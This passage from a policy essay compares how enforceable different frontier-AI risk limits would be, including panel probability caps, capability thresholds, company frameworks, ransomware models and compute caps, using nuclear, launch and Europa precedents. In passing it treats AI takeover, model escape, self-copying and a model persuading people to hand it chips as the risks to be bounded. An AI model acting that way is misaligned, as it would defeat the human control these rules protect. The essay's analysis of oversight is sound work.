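The probability calculations are still useful for judging what inspectors find. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. No accident had occurred, but the Commission later estimated that this and other faults had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, or 60 times the annual benchmark. Analysts could estimate this because they knew how the lid might fail and what equipment would then have to work. Before the discovery, the plant's calculated risk had been reassuring because the calculation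 left out the possibility of a hole in the lid.

### Keeping microbes out of Europa's ocean

Europa probably has an ocean under its ice, and microbes from Earth might grow there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes the guidelines that space agencies use to avoid contaminating other worlds. Its limit for a mission to Europa is a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a living organism from Earth into the ocean. The team that builds the spacecraft estimates this chance, and its own space agency reviews the estimate.

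Mission teams traditionally multiplied a chain of factors. Suppose, for example, that a spacecraft carries a million microbes at launch and one in 10 survives the journey. One in 100,000 of those survives the radiation near Jupiter, and the spacecraft has a one in 100 chance of hitting Europa. Ice movements have a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a surviving microbe down to the ocean, where it has a one in 10 chance of growing. The product is one in a million, 100 times below the limit. If each of the five factors after launch were three times as large, the result would be 243 times as large and the mission would exceed the limit.

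The factors may also depend on one another. A spacecraft that fails early and crashes into Europa spends less time in the radiation, so the missions most likely to deliver microbes are also the ones in which more microbes survive.

In 2012, the US National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* advised space agencies to stop multiplying such factors unless data clearly established the value, variation and independence of each. Nobody had such data for the biological factors. The council instead proposed a sequence of seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the destination has liquid water and whether heating the spacecraft to 60 degrees Celsius for five hours would kill the relevant organisms. Only one question involved a probability, namely whether the chance of the spacecraft reaching a habitable environment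 within 1,000 years was below one in 10,000. Scientists can estimate that chance from trajectories and geology.

COSPAR did not follow this advice, and its 2021 policy kept the limit for Europa and for Saturn's moon Enceladus. NASA applied the same limit to Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024. The mission's analysts modelled the chance of an impact, the effect of radiation and the movement of material through the ice. Those models are better than a list of guesses, but nobody could confirm the final figure by looking for microbes in an ocean under kilometres of ice.

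NASA has also protected Europa in a way that anyone can check. In 2003, while NASA could still control the Galileo spacecraft, it steered Galileo into Jupiter so that the spacecraft could never hit Europa. That made the uncertain biological factors irrelevant for Galileo.

### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

The limits worked best where analysts had a physical model of the harm, data on the things that might fail, and a system that changed slowly. In those cases, a rule that prescribed a single method kept assessors from reaching different answers.

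| Case | Physical model of the harm | Failure data | Stability of the system | Method fixed by rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste plant | Good for salt, rock and brine | A century of drilling records | Very high | Almost entirely |
| Launches | Good, though weaker for where debris falls after a breakup | Hundreds of flights | High for established rockets | In part |
| Reactors | Good | Long records for pumps and valves | High | Shared standards, but no binding limit |
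| Europa | Good for trajectories, poor for biology | Very little | High | Formula but not inputs |
| Frontier AI | None for takeover | Some for safeguards | Low | Possible |

The need for a physical model is the hardest condition for AI to meet. An engineer can calculate where a fuel tank will land because falling objects obey known laws, whatever the builder intended. No comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will try to do from its training and computing power. Analysts could use physical facts about AI, such as a model's need for suitable chips, to bound how fast the model could copy itself, but not to calculate how likely it is to persuade somebody to give it the chips.

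AI companies can collect data on their safeguards, much as reactor operators count pump failures. The launch industry also has records of complete failures, because a rocket can explode over the sea and its builders can try again. Nobody could try again after an irreversible AI takeover, so the AI data will not cover the last step toward catastrophe, just as the data on microbes does not cover the last step in contaminating Europa's ocean.

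Frontier AI also changes too fast for old records to count for much, unlike the salt bed in New Mexico, which has been there for about 250 million years. The FAA's draft guidance lists design changes that make a rocket's earlier flights less relevant or irrelevant. One is a significant increase in performance, which is why AI companies release new models. Under the same approach, many frontier models would be treated like vehicles with fewer than two flights, and the regulator would have to rely on similar models.

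None of the four calculations includes an adversary that plans. The waste rule covers accidental drilling, the reactor goals exclude sabotage, and debris and microbes don't act deliberately. These exclusions are reasonable where accidents are the main concern and other laws deal with attackers. An AI limit with the same exclusions would leave out deliberate misuse and takeover, which account for most of the danger it is supposed to control.

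A legislature could meet the last condition, since it can prescribe a method for anything. The EPA did this for future drilling, about which nobody knew much. But drilling was only one input to a model whose other parts rested on measurements, and the worst intrusion the EPA considered would contaminate part of New Mexico. In an AI calculation, the input without data may determine the whole result.

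Suppose a law required companies to assume a one-in-1,000 chance that an escaped model would take over. If each company could have at most one escape a month, the calculated risk could never exceed 0.1 percent a month, and no company could breach a monthly limit of 1 percent, however careless it was. If the law set the chance at one in five instead, the same limit would allow a 5 percent chance of an escape each month. Either way, the probability of catastrophe in a company's report would be the estimated chance of an escape multiplied by a number the legislature had chosen.

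## Which versions of an AI risk limit could a regulator enforce?

A legislature that doesn't want to choose that number can name the people who will estimate the risk and set a limit on their estimate. The 1 percent a month proposal works this way. Other designs limit an AI model's abilities, the damage calculated from a step-by-step model of an attack, or the computing power a company uses for research.

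### A number from a named panel

In the AI Futures Project's design, the government appoints several outside organisations as risk assessors, and every leading AI company must give them the same access as an employee. Each assessor estimates the existential risk from each company's operations over a stated future period. The regulator then compares a weighted average of the estimates with the limit. The weights are the same for every company, so an official can't give the harshest assessor more influence over a company the government dislikes.

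Assessors need to be inside an AI company because much of the risk depends on how its managers would behave. For example, assessors have to judge what the company would do if a training run produced a far more capable model than anyone expected. Some of this access already exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

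The limit's main attraction is that companies could choose how to reduce their risk. They could adopt a safer design that is ten times less efficient, pay for better monitoring, or give a named person the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model. The limit would also slow development mainly near the end of the transition to superhuman AI. In the project's view, extra time is worth most then, partly because AI systems at that stage could help with safety research.

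This limit is definite because the law refers to the average that a particular panel reports. It is checkable only in a narrow sense, since anyone with the estimates can redo the average, but another panel might reach a different verdict. Suppose half of all qualified assessors would put a company's monthly risk at 0.2 percent and the other half at 5 percent. If the law relied on one randomly chosen assessor, two assessors chosen this way would reach opposite verdicts half the time. The average of a randomly chosen panel of five would be below 1 percent only if all five said 0.2 percent, which would happen one time in 32, so two panels would disagree only about 6 percent of the time. A bigger panel makes the verdict more repeatable but doesn't show which half of the assessors is right.

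Compliance with the limit is refutable in a similarly narrow sense. The regulator could establish a breach before any catastrophe if a worrying test result pushed the panel's average above 1 percent, but nobody could show that the average itself was wrong.

The AI Futures Project admits most of this. Its design needs competent assessors who can resist companies' attempts to persuade them that a system is safe. Government abuse would be hard to expose, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement had been biased. A bribe to ignore a breach of a computing rule is easier to detect. Monthly estimates may also give companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results. The project would introduce simpler rules first, because a risk limit needs the most preparation.

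### Judging risk without a mature science

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the project's own blog in November 2026, argues against this kind of regime, in which a company may deploy a model only if it convinces outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. One objection is that such rules act too late, because a dangerous model can be stolen before it is deployed. A company that waits until danger is imminent may also find it harder to slow down than it expected. A limit on the risk from a company's whole operation partly avoids this problem, because assessors can include the risk of theft.

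The other objection applies to any panel. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would probably continue dangerous development with the panel's approval. Westover concludes that there is no mature science of risk assessment to support such decisions, and Ziosi and colleagues also find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

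If the company bears the burden of proof, the lack of a science would force an honest auditor to refuse every such model, and the rule would work as a ban, like Russell's limit. Westover's conclusion therefore depends on a prediction that auditors would give way to companies. That is plausible, since an auditor without an agreed method would struggle to defend a finding that a company disputes. But Westover also lists the opposite failure as a smaller worry, that the rules might delay development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

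The best answer came a day later from Lifland (2026), a colleague who largely agrees with Westover. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* discusses Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block the training or deployment of models that present an "unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland accepts that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but argues that the government should have this power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest.

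This is persuasive because, if the law doesn't appoint a panel, a company's managers will make the judgement instead, using the same immature science and with far more to gain from a favourable answer. Westover agrees that governments should consider risk assessments when deciding how fast AI development should go.

But Lifland's answer justifies a power to block rather than a numerical limit. An official with that power can treat the panel's figure as one piece of evidence and explain why it was or wasn't decisive. A numerical limit would remove that discretion, even when the figure was just above or below 1 percent. The proposal Lifland quotes would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and a court could enforce that process without deciding what the true probability was.

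### A risk goal behind capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that regulators and companies use a probability mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Someone first sets an acceptable level of risk. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded that level. That degree of capability becomes the capability threshold. A company whose model reaches the threshold has to add safeguards, and inspectors test the model's capabilities.

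Suppose the goal is to keep the annual chance of a mass-casualty biological attack made possible by a certain model below one in 1,000. Analysts think that ten groups a year would try to build a weapon with the model's help. They also think that one in 100 of the groups that succeeded because of the model would go on to cause mass casualties. The model can then be allowed to make the difference for at most one group in 100, since

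10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The regulator could test this by having 300 volunteers with skills like the groups' attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work. If none succeeds because of the model's help, then by the zero-event bound, the rate of such successes is below about one in 100 with 95 percent confidence.

A rule about the volunteers passes all three tests. It states exactly what must not happen, another laboratory can repeat the trial, and a failed trial reveals a breach before anyone gets hurt. The numbers are invented, and the weak point is the estimate that ten groups would try. If 100 would try, the real risk is one in 100, ten times the goal, even though the company has obeyed the law. The regulator can correct that mistake by tightening the threshold for every company, without accusing any of them of a breach.

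Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions without determining them, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. Few incidents have happened, the worst harms are rare or unforeseen, and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Companies also gain from low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, which prevents any one assessor from controlling the final figure. A company might reasonably keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggests is too loose if it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

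Risk thresholds can still have some direct effect in this scheme. If an estimate exceeded a threshold, the company might have to commission further tests by outsiders, or notify its board or the regulator, which could have a veto. A company whose estimate was ten times too high would then have to spend some weeks on testing rather than lose its right to operate.

Some regulators set two limits instead of a single cutoff. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under such schemes, an operator whose risk falls between the limits has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The British limits are a factor of 100 apart, so a moderate error in the risk estimate can't move a plant from broadly acceptable to unacceptable.

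### What companies have put in writing

Since 2024, many companies have adopted capability thresholds without the risk level that was supposed to justify them. Three companies had published such policies when Koessler and colleagues wrote. By December 2025 there were twelve, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The median overall score was 18 percent, and Anthropic had the highest at 34 percent.

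Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13 on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and every other company scored below 10. No company combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but left unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind said it attached no risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

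The companies also avoided numbers that would be much easier to test. None committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards in use, such as letting fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass them succeed. None fully justified its claim that safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance once a model reached a given threshold. The capability thresholds were often vague too, although OpenAI gave a figure for AI that improves itself. Its threshold is met when progress equal to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

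These scores cover only published commitments, and a company may use more precise figures internally. The scores also involve judgement, and Stelling and most of the co-authors worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management specialist that had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. Still, the wording of these frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A prosecutor would struggle to show a violation by a company that had promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

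Outside assessors have not yet supplied the missing probabilities, since METR's risk report gives none. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. As Lifland quotes it, that proposal covers alignment, monitoring and security but would not require companies to give a number.

### Ransomware, step by step

The most detailed attempt to produce such numbers concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. In each of them,

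annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

One model covers criminals who break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through software flaws. They copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI. They started with roughly 700 affiliates, criminals who use software supplied by a ransomware operator, and assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person teams with the right skills. They estimated that 40 percent of those teams attack businesses of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29 percent of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten teams, with a range of 1 to 40 under less and more generous assumptions at each stage.

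The researchers estimated that a ten-person team could make about 150 attempts a year, while past attacks suggested 350. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Together, the best guesses imply 2,000 attacks a year, but the total would be 75 if both figures were at the bottom of their ranges and 20,000 if both were at the top. That range does not yet account for AI, the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does.

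To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. The experts discussed and then revised their answers. A computer drew thousands of combinations from the revised ranges, using one expert's answers at a time, to produce a distribution of annual damage.

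An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself a product of estimates, each of which assumes that the step before succeeded. Small errors in these estimates therefore multiply, as they do in the calculation for Europa.

The researchers approached 43 experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and this one model required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. The researchers therefore also had a language model play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. If a legal limit fell between the two estimates, compliance would depend on which group the regulator asked. Murray and colleagues advise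 against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

The numbers could improve because ransomware attacks happen every year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that putting a figure on each step helps experts find where they disagree. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the next year's losses hardly change, its developers know they need to review it. Cybercrime records are poor because failed attacks rarely get reported and victims often hide successful ones, but a tenfold increase would be hard to miss. A regulator can learn this way about ransomware because society will survive the model's errors.

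For the method to produce a compliance quantity, its estimates must also reflect what a company does. At present, these models assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so a company that made its safeguards twice as hard to bypass would get the same number. Murray and colleagues say another factor could represent the chance of getting past the safeguards. A regulator would need that factor before using such a model to judge a company.

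A coarser approach may be enough when the limit is far from the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises 2025 work in which Wisakanto and colleagues multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. They sort likelihoods into bands that span orders of magnitude. Suppose assessors can place each of the three probabilities only between one in 100 and one in 10. The product is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. A regulator could find compliance with a limit of 1 percent and a breach of a limit of one in 100 million, but could not tell whether a limit of one in 10,000 had been met.

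The step-by-step method is much weaker for AI takeover, although its developers hope to apply it to loss of control. The ransomware calculation starts from attacks that already happen and estimates how AI changes them. For an attack that nobody attempts yet, the starting numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, so the analyst has nothing to scale up. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new AI threats would need a different kind of model.

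### A cap on computing power

Auditors can count computing power much more easily than they can estimate damage. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job that runs on their chips and convert the hours into a common unit. The companies would classify each job by whether it improves AI capabilities, publish the totals, and have an independent auditor verify them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. A cap would force the company to move much of the 64 percent to other uses.

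The hardest part is classifying research as safety or capabilities work. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps with safety, and they admit they can't define the category crisply. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would make the distinction matter less by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code they produce with the computing power set aside for safety. If a company used that share to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would benefit too.

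A compute cap is definite once the law includes classification rules, and two auditors with the same logs should usually agree. It is also refutable, because finding a mislabelled training run or an undeclared chip cluster would prove a breach long before a catastrophe.

Such a cap is only loosely connected to risk. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They think this delay most likely would not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up a stronger regime.

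A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research also weakens as companies grow. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent reduces it by a factor of about 4.3, so a company that increased its total computing power by the same factor would use as much for capabilities research as before. Westover suggests avoiding this problem by limiting AI research to a fixed amount, such as 10 percent of what was spent on computing at the end of 2026. Better algorithms could still let a company do more research with the same amount.

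A waiting period is another rule that inspectors could check without estimating a probability. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know when the company finished the model and which models its researchers used during the waiting period.

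A risk limit would need much of the same auditing. Larsen and Dean point out that a company could follow a safeguard on its declared computing power and ignore it on the rest, and assessors who didn't know about the rest would underestimate the risk. Once the audits exist, the law could use the panel's estimate to adjust the cap. For example, if the panel's average estimate for any company rose above 1 percent a month, the regulator would have to lower the cap for the whole industry or publish its reasons for not doing so. A company would then break the law only by exceeding the cap, which an auditor could prove. The disadvantage is that careful companies would have to slow down because of a careless one.
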